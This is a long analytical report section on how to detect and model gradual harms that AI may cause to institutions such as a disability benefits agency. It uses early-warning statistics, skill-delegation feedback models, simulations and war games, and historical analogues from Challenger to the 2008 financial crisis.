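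They also examine chains in which a slow system tips and causes a faster one to tip. Warnings about the faster system may then appear only once the slower one is already tipping. If the disability agency depends on a supplier that takes years to weaken but two weeks to fail, the agency might get at most two weeks' notice from its own records, so it would do better to watch the supplier.

*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) recommends measuring extreme swings as a separate indicator from recovery speed, because a system can start to swing further towards a worse state without taking longer to recover. This requires enough data to include such swings.

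### Does any of this apply to AI and institutions?

No published study appears to have looked for critical slowing down in real data about AI's effects on people or institutions. The closest study is *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulates communities of AI agents and changes their values. Removing one value raised the autocorrelation of the population's size from 0.985 to 0.993, which the paper interprets as a sign that the community is closer to a tipping point. In the simple equation above, that increase would lengthen the half-life of a disturbance from about 46 steps to 99. But every member of these communities is a language model, so the result can't show how a human office would behave.

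*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) suggests watching for slowing down in people's skills as a warning sign, but doesn't test the idea. In its model, people gain skill by practising and lose it by delegating, and they delegate more as AI becomes more capable than they are. Human skill, measured from 0 to 1, stays above 0.80 when AI is below 80 per cent of expert ability. It falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 85 per cent, and to 0.16 at 90 per cent.

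Park and colleagues call this threshold a hypothesis, with good reason. They used single comparisons, including the disputed Polish colonoscopy result, to estimate how quickly people forget, and such comparisons can't show whether skill declines suddenly or gradually. Their basic equations have no tipping point at 85 per cent. It appears when random fluctuations push simulated people into dependence early, and slowing down is a poor guide to changes triggered by chance. GPT-4 had already reached 86 per cent by March 2023 on their average of four professional tests, so an institution that began measuring now would have no readings from before the supposed threshold.

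Other models make tipping plausible under some conditions. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), losing skill makes people rely on AI more, which erodes their skill further. This loop can produce two stable states, one with high adoption and one with low, but only if it outweighs the opposing effect of AI-assisted work becoming less distinctive as more people produce it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) lists further models with tipping points or irreversible dependence. These models don't establish that a particular agency has a tipping point. If a tenth of an agency's experts retire each year and nobody replaces them, competence will decline without one, and the decline will show in the average sooner than in the variance, so a cumulative-sum chart suits that case better.

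*Below the Surface* (2026) applies the valley picture to science as an institution, and warns that these signals raise many false alarms and often fail on real data. Short records make both problems worse. When there is no true autocorrelation, the standard error of an estimate from n readings is about 1 ÷ √n. For twenty yearly readings that is 0.22, so chance alone could produce an estimate of 0.4. Detecting a rise is harder still. If autocorrelation truly rises from 0.3 in the first ten years to 0.7 in the last ten, the increase is barely larger than the standard error of the difference, about 0.38.

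AI also changes the institution during those twenty years. A supplier may replace the model several times a year, and each new version can alter how often the tool is wrong, how much staff rely on it and how they respond to a bad week. Data from a window that spans an update therefore mixes two different systems. The tool may also reduce variance by making decisions more uniform, even while recovery gets slower. And if adoption moves faster than staff can adjust, the agency comes under the kind of rapid pressure that makes the usual indicators fail.

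Daily case records partly solve this problem. With 250 working days in each of two years, the standard error for the same rise from 0.3 to 0.7 falls to about 0.08, so the analyst would very likely detect it. But more frequent readings help only with disturbances that fade quickly. If an office takes a year to recover half the skill it lost, a year of daily data covers just one half-life, however many readings it contains. Small daily samples also add sampling error. If that error makes up half the variance in the readings, a true autocorrelation of 0.8 will show up as about 0.4. The number of claims waiting each morning is a better measure than a score based on ten rechecked files, because it counts every case.

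An agency with many offices can also compare them at one moment instead of following one for years. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) shows that the variance between units combines lasting differences in what is normal for each unit with fluctuations around those normal levels. Only the fluctuations necessarily relate to slowing down, so the analyst should first subtract each office's baseline. Even then, a disturbance that moves every office by the same amount adds nothing to the variance between them, and faults in an AI model that all the offices share could produce such a disturbance.

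The agency could start by timing how long the daily backlog takes to return to normal after each public holiday or system outage. It should log every software update, begin a new measurement window after each one, and track an office without the tool in the same way. The yearly drills described earlier measure recovery more directly, since the agency chooses the size and date of the disturbance and doesn't have to estimate an autocorrelation.

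## Modelling harms that have not yet happened

There is hardly any direct evidence of AI making a whole institution less competent, so an analyst at the disability agency has no earlier collapse to compare its data with. A model can partly make up for this. The analyst writes down how people might behave, works out what follows, and changes one assumption at a time to find out which ones produce the harm. The result shows what would have to be true for the harm to happen, and therefore what to measure, but it does not forecast whether the harm will happen.

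| Kind of model | What it needs | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback model | A few quantities, and how fast each one changes the others | Whether a change dies out or feeds on itself | Averages hide differences between people, and the equations may leave out whatever would stop the loop |
| Simulation of many agents | Rules for how each person or firm behaves and whom they deal with | Patterns that appear only when many people act at once | It has so many settings that some of them will produce almost any result |
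| Game theory | The players, their options and what each stands to gain | Why sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off | Real people may want other things or see other options |
| War game | Experienced players and a believable scenario | Choices and misunderstandings that the designers didn't expect | There are few runs, and nobody lives with the consequences |

Kilian recommends simulation and scenario mapping for structural risks, and many studies combine several of these methods.

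### A small model of skill and delegation

The following feedback model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. S is the caseworkers' average skill, from 0 to 1, which the agency could measure as the share of test files they decide correctly with the tool off. A is the share of work they delegate to the tool. In each period,

change in S = 0.2(1 − A)(1 − S) − 0.1AS

The first term is learning. People learn from the work they do themselves, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more.

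If a manager fixes the share of delegated work, A, skill settles at the level where learning and forgetting balance. That level is 0.67 when A is 0.5 and 0.18 when A is 0.9. A skill level of 0.18 is bad, but the agency can reverse the loss by lowering A again.

The outcome changes if caseworkers delegate more as they become less skilled. Suppose that

A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(10(S − 0.6)))

They then delegate 12 per cent of the work when their skill is 0.8, half of it at 0.6 and 88 per cent at 0.4. Skill now settles near 0.99 if it starts above a threshold of about 0.55, and near 0.005 if it starts below. An office that starts at 0.60 gains about 0.01 in the first period, and one that starts at 0.50 loses about 0.01. Both changes are too small to cause concern, but the first office ends up with almost perfect skill and the second with almost none. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026)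 uses a more detailed model and also attributes the long-run risk to this link between reliance and skill, rather than to AI assistance itself.

At the threshold, caseworkers delegate about 62 per cent of the work. Two offices could both have a skill of 0.55 and delegate that share. In one, a rule fixes the share, so skill stays where it is. In the other, caseworkers choose for themselves, and skill could fall towards zero after a small setback. Figures on skill and adoption would be the same in both offices. The analyst therefore also needs to measure how delegation responds when skill changes, for example by following the same caseworkers for several months.

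The model also suggests a remedy. A rule that stops caseworkers from delegating more than 60 per cent of the work would remove the low outcome, because skill would then always recover past the threshold. That figure depends on the invented numbers, as the threshold does:

| Change to the model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| People forget twice as fast | 0.67 |
| People learn twice as fast | 0.44 |
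| People delegate half of their work at a skill of 0.7 instead of 0.6 | 0.73 |
| Delegation responds half as sharply to skill (5 in place of 10) | None: skill always settles near 0.90 |

An office with a skill of 0.60 is safe in the first row and in danger in the second. The analyst must therefore estimate how fast people learn and forget before judging how close an office is to danger. The threshold in this model depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving the speed of learning is as harmful as doubling the speed of forgetting.

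The last row has no trap, but recovery can still be very slow. An office that starts with no skill takes about 250 periods to reach 0.6, which is nearly 21 years if a period is a month. For the people who depend on that office, such a long recovery may be little better than a permanent loss.

### What larger feedback models add

A population's average skill doesn't show which people have the skill. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Renaud Lambiotte models each person's skill separately and lets people copy colleagues who seem to be doing better. In this model, two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end in opposite states.

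In one set of simulations, 70 per cent of people started out using AI, and average skill was 0.6. By Lambiotte's estimate of the dividing line, the population gives up AI if all of the non-users and 43 per cent of the users are skilled, but everyone ends up using AI if those figures are 40 and 69 per cent. Skill among non-users affects the outcome about three times as much as skill among users, because users' skill keeps eroding until they stop using AI. In one setting, average skill alone predicted the outcome of 81 per cent of runs. Equations that tracked each group's skill separately and included the spread of skill among non-users predicted 97 per cent. An agency should therefore report test scores separately for staff who rely on the tool and staff who still work by hand.

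Lambiotte also finds that whether a population can return to working without AI depends on how fast people relearn. How fast they forget mostly affects how easily the population slips into dependence. A brief advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can have a lasting effect. When Lambiotte doubled AI's benefit in the model for about 16 time units and then returned it to its original level, the population could stay dependent. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, that is about 16 weeks, and a supplier's free trial could last that long.

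The amount of unaided practice needed to maintain skill varies between models. In Park and colleagues' simulations with highly capable AI, making people do a fifth of their work unaided raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still low, and two-fifths raised it only to 0.53. In the small model above, two-fifths restores almost all of their skill.

A self-reinforcing feedback loop can level off, though verbal descriptions often make it sound unstoppable. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes leaders who use AI on problems so unclear that nobody can tell when its advice is wrong. Undetected errors lead to misplaced trust, trust weakens oversight, and AI use spreads further. This may well happen, but the spread could still level off. The last row of the table above has the same loop between skill and delegation as the other rows, yet skill settles at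 0.90. Pathway diagrams can't show whether a loop will level off either, because an arrow gives the direction of an effect but not its strength.

Equations can also build in the conclusion. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models an institution's capacity to challenge AI recommendations. Each year, the equation multiplies capacity by 1 minus a loss from delegation and a loss from disuse. Neither loss can be negative, so capacity can never grow. Sahoo tests slower and faster rates, which put the point of no return between 8 and 50 years. But no choice of rates could have produced a recovery, so the test can't support the claim that decline is hard to reverse.

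This illustrates the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts leave out whatever would limit a risk. An analyst should check that the equations allow a good outcome before treating a bad one as a finding.

### When sensible choices add up to a bad result

Game theory suits harms that come from incentives. Suppose two neighbouring agencies share a pool of staff who move between them. When an agency trains staff, it pays 3 units and both agencies gain 2 each. If both train, each gains 4 and pays 3, a net gain of 1. But an agency that stops training while its neighbour continues gains 2 and pays nothing. If its neighbour has stopped, an agency that continues gains 2 and pays 3, a net loss of 1. Whatever the other does, each agency does better by stopping, so both stop and gain nothing.

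The quantity to watch here is the gap between what training costs an agency and what the agency gets back. If a subsidy cut the cost below 2, both agencies would train. Incentives can also change in larger games. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the geopolitical race to build such systems and finds that adding the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation would then depend on whether governments believe in those risks, which researchers can ask about.

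*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, applies game theory to an electricity grid. The players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much to take on for their consumers. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff, and everyone loses when supply and demand don't match. At each step, the simulation picks one player at random, and that player can change its plan unless a network fault has cut it off. Players usually choose options with high payoffs, but occasionally they choose a bad one.

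The researchers tested four possible benefits of AI, one at a time:

- considering every possible plan, where operators without AI consider only plans close to their current one
- acting more often
- losing the network connection less often
- choosing the best available option more reliably

For each benefit, they varied the number of operators with AI from one of each kind to about a dozen, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level.

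Only the first benefit led to harm. When few operators had it, the grid's total welfare rose and stayed high. When more operators had it, welfare rose faster, but more runs later fell into a much worse state. In the basic version of the game, no run that settled in that state recovered.

This happens because an operator who can choose any plan can also make a very large mistake, and the next operator may be unable to compensate or may make another mistake. Operators without AI can make only small changes, so their errors are easy to correct, and they steady the grid while they are in the majority. A trial with a few AI-equipped operators would therefore have looked like a success without showing what happens when most operators have AI. An analyst could monitor the largest change each operator's software can make in one step, and how many operators have software that can make a change that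 large. Restricting AI-equipped operators to small changes kept the simulated grid out of the worst state, although it settled below its best level.

The result depends heavily on what "AI" means in the game. Tapia and colleagues tested each benefit separately, so the operators who could consider every plan were no better at choosing among them. Real AI might both widen the options and reduce mistakes, and the study doesn't show which effect would be larger. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier grid model they adapted, and their version has no overloaded lines or spreading blackouts. They call their findings suggestive. The study is a good reason to ask grid operators about step sizes, but poor evidence that AI will make real grids less efficient.

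### Institutions made of language models

In older simulations, programmers had to write a rule for everything an agent might do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this often made agents too simple and unable to respond to events the rules didn't cover. Researchers can now give a language model a written description of a person and have it generate that person's actions. Some platforms run thousands or millions of these agents.

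Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose using such agents to stress-test institutions before a harm appears. Researchers could send a simulated agency more and more AI-written comments to find the volume at which officials can no longer pick out the useful ones. They could also examine how the range of opinions changes when most of a simulated public uses the same model, or how much harder a false belief becomes to correct the longer a flattering assistant reinforces it. The proposal includes checking results against real-world baselines, because the agents inherit the biases of the models that run them.

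If one language model plays every citizen in the second experiment, their opinions may be alike before any of them consults an assistant. The researchers would need to compare the simulated public with real people who don't use AI, or they could mistake a flaw in the simulation for an effect of the technology.

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) is close to the institutional half of this proposal. It simulates voters, a parliament, and the parliament's dealings with government departments and interest groups. In one part, 100 simulated voters choose among seven invented parties, see the results as a poll, and vote again. The researchers can switch off one mechanism and hold everything else constant, which nobody can do with a real parliament. They report that the agents reproduce some important patterns known from political science.

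Under some voting systems, the researchers told the agents about wasted votes and named the likely winners, so votes that look strategic may come partly from the prompt. In the simulations of real countries, the researchers gave voters the previous election's results and matched their habitual loyalties to those results. A simulation that ranks the parties correctly may therefore provide little information beyond those earlier results.

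A simulation's rules can matter as much as its agents. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) simulated a market with four buyers and four sellers, all played by language models. It kept the buyers' valuations and the sellers' costs fixed and varied the trading rules. When a central system collected sealed bids and matched them, the agents achieved 89 per cent of the possible gains. When buyers and sellers bargained in random pairs, they achieved 56 per cent. Three other sets of rules gave results between 66 and 72 per cent.

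The ranking of the models also changed with the rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 per cent under the central system but 35 per cent in a continuous auction, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81. Someone who tested only one set of rules would have misjudged one of the models. The designers of a stress test of the disability agency would need to copy details that may seem minor, such as who sees a file first and whether a caseworker can reopen it. They should also vary these details to see whether the result changes.

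### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

People trading an asset in laboratory experiments often push its price far above its underlying value before the price crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models in this kind of experiment mostly kept prices near the underlying value and seldom produced such booms and crashes. The paper advises against using the models as substitutes for human participants.

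A regulator who tested a market with AI agents that lack the habits that make real markets unstable could wrongly conclude that the market was stable. More capable models won't necessarily fix this, since a model that reasons better may make even fewer human mistakes.

There is less evidence about public services. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) simulates how citizens react to burdensome procedures, and acknowledges that more human data is needed to validate the method, particularly from public administration. If a simulated claimant calmly fills in a third form, the agency still learns little about how a real claimant who is ill and behind on the rent would react.

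The objection is weaker when the agents stand for AI systems. If trading firms plan to let language models trade, language models are the right participants for the test, provided they are the same models the firms will use, with the same instructions. Simulations are therefore more trustworthy for predicting how AI systems will interact with each other than for predicting how the public will respond to them.

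*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, suggests that simulations would also suit tasks such as staffing for regular public events or predictable surges in hospital demand. These events recur, so planners can compare each simulation with what happened and correct it. They could not correct a simulation of a slow loss of human influence this way, because the loss would not recur. The study also warns that as users come to trust a simulation, they may overlook its errors and demographic biases.

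### War games with human players

In a war game or tabletop exercise, people play the decision-makers in an invented scenario, and the organisers record what they choose and why. This avoids having to guess how the participants, at least, would behave.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) used a war game to compare people with language models. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts decided how the United States should respond to a fictional crisis with China. The researchers then gave the scenario to language models, which either decided for a team directly or first simulated the discussion among its members. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on individual actions. The simulated discussions were poor and unrealistically harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the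 models' choices.

If the simulated members of an institution never argue, the institution will look more decisive than it is, so this finding also counts against using simulated committees in stress tests. The human results are limited too, because the experts knew that no one would die and because their choices in one crisis can't show how a welfare agency would behave.

The disability agency could run a tabletop exercise about its own work. Managers from several offices would form teams and learn that the tool may have been refusing valid claims for a week. Every team would get the same evidence and options, such as stopping the tool, rechecking a sample or waiting for the supplier. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would have ten minutes to decide, and the other half two hours. The organisers would record each decision, who made it and what information the team asked for. The agency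 could find that the hurried teams mostly left the decision to the supplier, which it might never learn from its logs.

The main weakness is the small number of teams. Because members of a team decide together, 200 players in teams of five provide only 40 decisions. By the formula used earlier for colonoscopies, an exercise with about 20 teams in each group could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30 per cent of teams stopping the tool in one group and 70 per cent in the other. When differences are smaller, an exercise is better for discovering unexpected behaviour than for estimating how common it is.

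Policy-makers in the emergency planning study also complained that tabletop exercises did little to help them reason about many people acting and reacting at the same time. An agency could use an exercise to learn how managers respond to a fault and then put those responses into a simulation of the whole system.

### Checking a model before relying on it

An analyst can check parts of a model even when the harm it describes hasn't happened. The analyst can test whether the model reproduces a past case that wasn't used to set its numbers, and whether it correctly predicts something that people will soon be able to measure. In both tests, the model should be more accurate than a simple trend, such as a straight line through past data. The analyst can also vary the model's assumptions over their plausible range and report how often the harm appears.

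Park and colleagues compared their model with 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The scores came from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and the model matched them closely. Separate trend lines for each country matched them even more closely, but needed 30 adjustable numbers compared with the model's three. The model did better on a standard measure that penalises complexity.

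This is weaker support than it seems, because the test used data on the internet, not AI. The researchers also supplied each country's internet use as an input, so the test involved their equation for skill but not the one for delegation. Without both equations the model has no threshold, so a good match can't show that a threshold exists. The comparison with the trend lines may not have been fair either. The model uses the same three numbers for every country, which can't account for Finland starting far above Indonesia, so it presumably took each country's first score as given, while the trend lines had to estimate their starting points.

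A better test would use a prediction on which the models disagree. Park and colleagues suggest testing whether people regain their skill if the AI goes away after they have lost most of it. The simple trends predict a recovery, while Park and colleagues' model predicts almost none. An agency would not want to wait for that result, because the harm would already have happened.

The small model of skill and delegation makes an earlier prediction possible. If an office's skill is 0.50 and falling by about 0.01 per period, a straight-line projection puts it at 0.40 after ten periods, while the model predicts 0.33. Telling those apart would take about 380 test files. After four periods, the two predictions differ by less than 0.02, which is too little for any practical test to detect.

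Delegation changes sooner. The model predicts that the share of work caseworkers give to the tool will rise from 73 to about 82 per cent over those four periods, which the agency can check in its ordinary logs. A rise would support the model only modestly, because it could have other causes, such as a better tool or an order from management. But if skill falls and caseworkers delegate no more than before, the loop that produces the threshold is not operating in that office, and the analyst should stop using the model there.

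## Learning from historical cases

Besides building models, an analyst can study other slow harms that have already run their course. Their records can show what people noticed beforehand, how much time they had and how they used it. Using such a case as an analogue takes five steps:

1. Say which mechanism the case and AI might share, in a form that could turn out to be false.
2. List the signals that people could see at the time, relying on documents written before the harm.
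3. Find out when each signal first appeared, when someone first warned about it, when anyone with authority acted, and when the harm occurred.
4. Look for cases where the same signals appeared and no disaster followed.
5. Name the differences from AI, and say whether each one makes the warning stronger or weaker.

The fourth step takes the most work, because hardly anyone investigates an accident that didn't happen. Skipping it makes almost any signal look predictive. Suppose ten of 1,000 organisations have a disaster. Nine of those ten had been tolerating small faults, but so had 400 of the other 990. A researcher who studies only the disasters will find tolerated faults in 90 per cent of them. But only nine of the 409 organisations that tolerated faults (2.2 per cent) had a disaster, so an analyst who predicted one from this signal would almost always be wrong. The signal is still useful,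 because the risk was 13 times as high as in the other organisations.

### Organisations that drift into danger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It occurs when an organisation repeatedly departs from its own safety standard and nothing bad happens, until people treat the departure as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. The managers who approved the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch believed it was safe.

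Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building AI are prone to the same drift. They describe four mechanisms:

- pressure to deliver, which shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution
- past success that people mistake for evidence of safety
- "structural secrecy", where the division of labour keeps information from those who could act on it
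- overseers who grow too close to the organisations they oversee

They illustrate these with three disasters, which fit the theory and the comparison with AI to different degrees.

***Challenger*.** Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers first found one eroded by hot gas in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight. Erosion recurred on later flights, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to accept the erosion. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer argued against launching in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven astronauts.

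Leaving out uneventful cases contributed to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that managers had compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. When the undamaged flights are included, damage is more common at low temperatures. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%.

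Barkett and colleagues compare good benchmark scores and uneventful releases to the safe shuttle flights. This is their most convincing comparison, because a developer that cites earlier releases as evidence that a more capable model is safe is making the same mistake. Their example of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is less conclusive, because a single incident resembles the first eroded O-ring. It becomes normalised only if the developer starts to treat similar behaviour as acceptable. An analyst should therefore compare how the developer classifies and responds to the next few incidents.

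**Three Mile Island.** On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at this Pennsylvania nuclear plant stuck open. Confusing instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The president's commission on the accident found that a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and that the operators there had also cut back the cooling. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors called for clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

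Davis-Besse is the kind of comparison that the fourth step calls for, because the fault and the operators' mistake were much the same as at Three Mile Island, but the outcome was different. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed.

The case fits structural secrecy well but Vaughan's idea less well, because the operators misunderstood this failure rather than growing used to it. Barkett and colleagues point instead to years of informal workarounds at the plant. Their evidence of secrecy at AI developers includes safety researchers who resigned in public, but a resignation may only show that managers heard an objection and rejected it, as happened before the *Challenger* launch. An auditor could distinguish the two by sampling safety findings and recording whether each reached the person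 who approved the release, and what that person did about it. A closer parallel to Davis-Besse would be a benefits agency that finds a fault in a shared AI tool while the other agencies never hear of it.

**The Boeing 737 MAX.** Boeing modified an old design to compete with a new Airbus. It added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, then gave that software more control while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second aircraft crashed in March 2019.

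The 737 MAX had been in service only since 2017, so it had no long history of tolerated faults like that of the O-rings. Boeing largely checked its own work, as AI developers do. Barkett and colleagues call this an "erosion" of oversight, but the word suits Boeing better than AI, because the FAA had strong powers and delegated them, whereas most AI regulators never had such powers. An analyst looking for a decline in AI oversight may therefore find none, and would do better to measure how many safety tests outsiders can run without the developer's permission.

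Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are worse off than past organisations because mechanisms of drift that once "appeared singly" now appear together. But their own accounts show these mechanisms appearing together in the past, with both schedule pressure and false assurance at NASA, and both competition and weak oversight at Boeing. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in every industry it examined, including healthcare and rail. This supports the claim that drift is common, but it also makes drift a poor predictor of catastrophe, because most organisations in those industries never have one.

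They accept that their evidence is equally consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and they propose a way to distinguish learning from normalising deviance. A developer that is learning would revise its safety policies after new safety findings, while one that is normalising deviance would loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release.

This test needs a baseline too. If rivals release major models at random, on average every 30 days, about 63 per cent of policy changes will fall within 30 days after a release by chance. So if 13 of 20 looser rules came within that window, it would not be evidence of drift. The analyst should check whether looser rules follow releases this closely more often than stricter ones do.

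### The 2008 financial crisis

Before 2008, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock met its capital requirements and raised its interim dividend by 30 per cent in July 2007. By September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. Its capital ratio did not measure how much it depended on investors who could stop lending to it, or how much debt had built up across the country.

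The credit-to-GDP gap measures that wider build-up. It is the debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend in that percentage. Analysts calculate the trend for each date using only data up to that date. A gap of 10 means debt is 10 percentage points of GDP above its trend.

How well the credit gap warns of a crisis depends on which lenders it includes. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013) compared a gap based on lending by domestic banks with one based on credit from all sources, using 33 crises in a sample of 39 economies. A warning counted as correct if a crisis began within three years. The false alarm rate in the last column below is the product of two of Drehmann's figures.

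| Gap that triggers a warning | Crises signalled, bank credit only | Crises signalled, all credit | Quiet periods with a false alarm, all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 91% | 44% |
| 6 | 73% | 82% | 27% |
| 10 | 48% | 70% | 15% |

In Britain, the gap for bank credit showed no large build-up before the 2008 crisis, while the gap for all credit had been rising since the early 2000s. Investors other than banks had funded much of the boom, partly by buying bundles of loans. *For warning signs of the next global financial crisis* (Tran, 2026) describes further growth in lending outside banks since then, so analysts still need to check what their data cover. The disability agency could have the same problem if it logs every use of its official tool but has no record of caseworkers pasting files into a chatbot at home.

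Because quiet periods are far more common than crises, even a 15 per cent false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Duprey, Grieder and Hogg (2017), in *Recent Evolution of Canada’s Credit-to-GDP Gap*, report that 74 per cent of episodes with a gap above 10 were not followed by a banking crisis. They also cite an estimate that such gaps came before two-thirds of past crises. Both figures can be true. If 20 of 30 crises followed a large gap, and another 57 large gaps led to no crisis, the indicator would have caught two-thirds of the crises, but 74 per cent of its warnings would have been false.

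Some of these errors are less serious than they look. Drehmann notes that warnings in Britain came four or more years before its last two crises, so the three-year rule counted the earliest ones as false. Germany had a large gap around 2000 and no crisis, but its banks did come under stress. In 2008 Germany had a crisis without a warning, because the losses came mainly from loans and investments in the United States and Ireland, which a measure of domestic debt can't detect.

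The credit-to-GDP gap's record also depends on how researchers define a crisis and calculate the trend. Duprey and colleagues report that the gap ranked 28th out of 31 indicators in a European study that used a new list of crises. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) tested it on 15 countries over almost 150 years. Reassuringly, the 2008 crisis did not dominate the results, but the best setting for the trend was very different from the standard one.

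Canada has been the most instructive test of the gap since 2008. By 2017, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put Canada's gap above the danger level. Duprey and colleagues, who worked at the Bank of Canada, calculated a gap of only 7.6, mainly because they left out state-owned companies, whose debts governments back. Leaving them out is reasonable, but anyone who redefines an indicator after it has signalled danger should publish both versions.

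*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, March 2018) added measures of household and foreign debt. Bloomberg News reported that the study placed China, Canada and Hong Kong among the economies most at risk (*Canada among nations most at risk of banking crisis, study says*, 2018). None of the three had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. But Canada had tightened its mortgage rules in January 2018, and governments supported borrowers during the pandemic, so the warning may have been false, or these measures may have prevented a crisis.

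Canadian household debt rose by 40 percentage points of GDP between 2001 and 2017, yet the household gap was close to zero because the trend had risen to match. An agency that recalculates its baseline every year can miss a gradual rise in the same way. The gap can also widen without any increase in borrowing if GDP falls.

The financial analogue supports measuring the whole system as well as each organisation in it. It is less useful for setting thresholds for AI, because Drehmann had 33 crises to learn from, while an analyst studying institutions that lost competence to AI has almost no cases.

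### Governments that need their citizens less

States funded by oil are a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' warning about states funded by taxes on AI profits. A government that sells oil can spend heavily while taxing people lightly, and political scientists have long argued that this reduces its need to bargain with its citizens.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after controlling for income and other differences. But countries differ in many ways that such data can't capture, and a weak government may rely on oil because it never managed to collect taxes.

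Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s. When they looked at later decades separately, the harmful effect reappeared. That date matters when using this case as an analogue, because the theory concerns money that reaches the government, not oil in the ground.

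An experiment gives more direct evidence about citizens. In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler randomly varied whether people in an Indonesian district thought of their local government's budget as coming from their taxes or from a windfall. Those who thought of it as tax money were more willing to monitor the government. This supports one step in the pathway, though the experiment covered a much shorter time than a country takes to change.

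Norway is the obvious case of the signal appearing without the harm. It already had democratic government and a working tax system when companies struck oil there in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. On balance, the evidence suggests that oil helps unaccountable governments stay in power more than it undermines established democracies.

AI differs from oil in ways that could make the problem worse. An oil state still needs people to staff its offices and army, whereas a state with capable enough AI might need far fewer. AI companies also have leverage because they can move some of their business abroad, which is impossible with an oil field. But if the profits from AI went to many ordinary businesses, the government would still have a broad tax base.

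An analyst could track the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. Suppose these taxes raise 60 billion a year and AI companies pay 10 billion. If the companies' payments rise to 90 billion, people's share falls from 86 to 40 per cent, even though they pay as much as before. This share measures only the government's financial dependence on people, so the analyst would also need an indicator of accountability, such as how often the government changes a policy after losing a vote or a court case.

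### Late warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects 14 histories of hazards such as radiation and asbestos. Each history had to give the dates of the first credible warning and the main responses. The closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that the delay between warning and response was often decades and sometimes more than a century.

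Asbestos had one of the longest delays between early warning and ban. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* starts with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry that a patient had reported nine deaths among people from his workroom, but nobody checked. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions before 1969, and it banned asbestos about a century after Deane's report. A Dutch estimate suggests that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of 52,600 victims.

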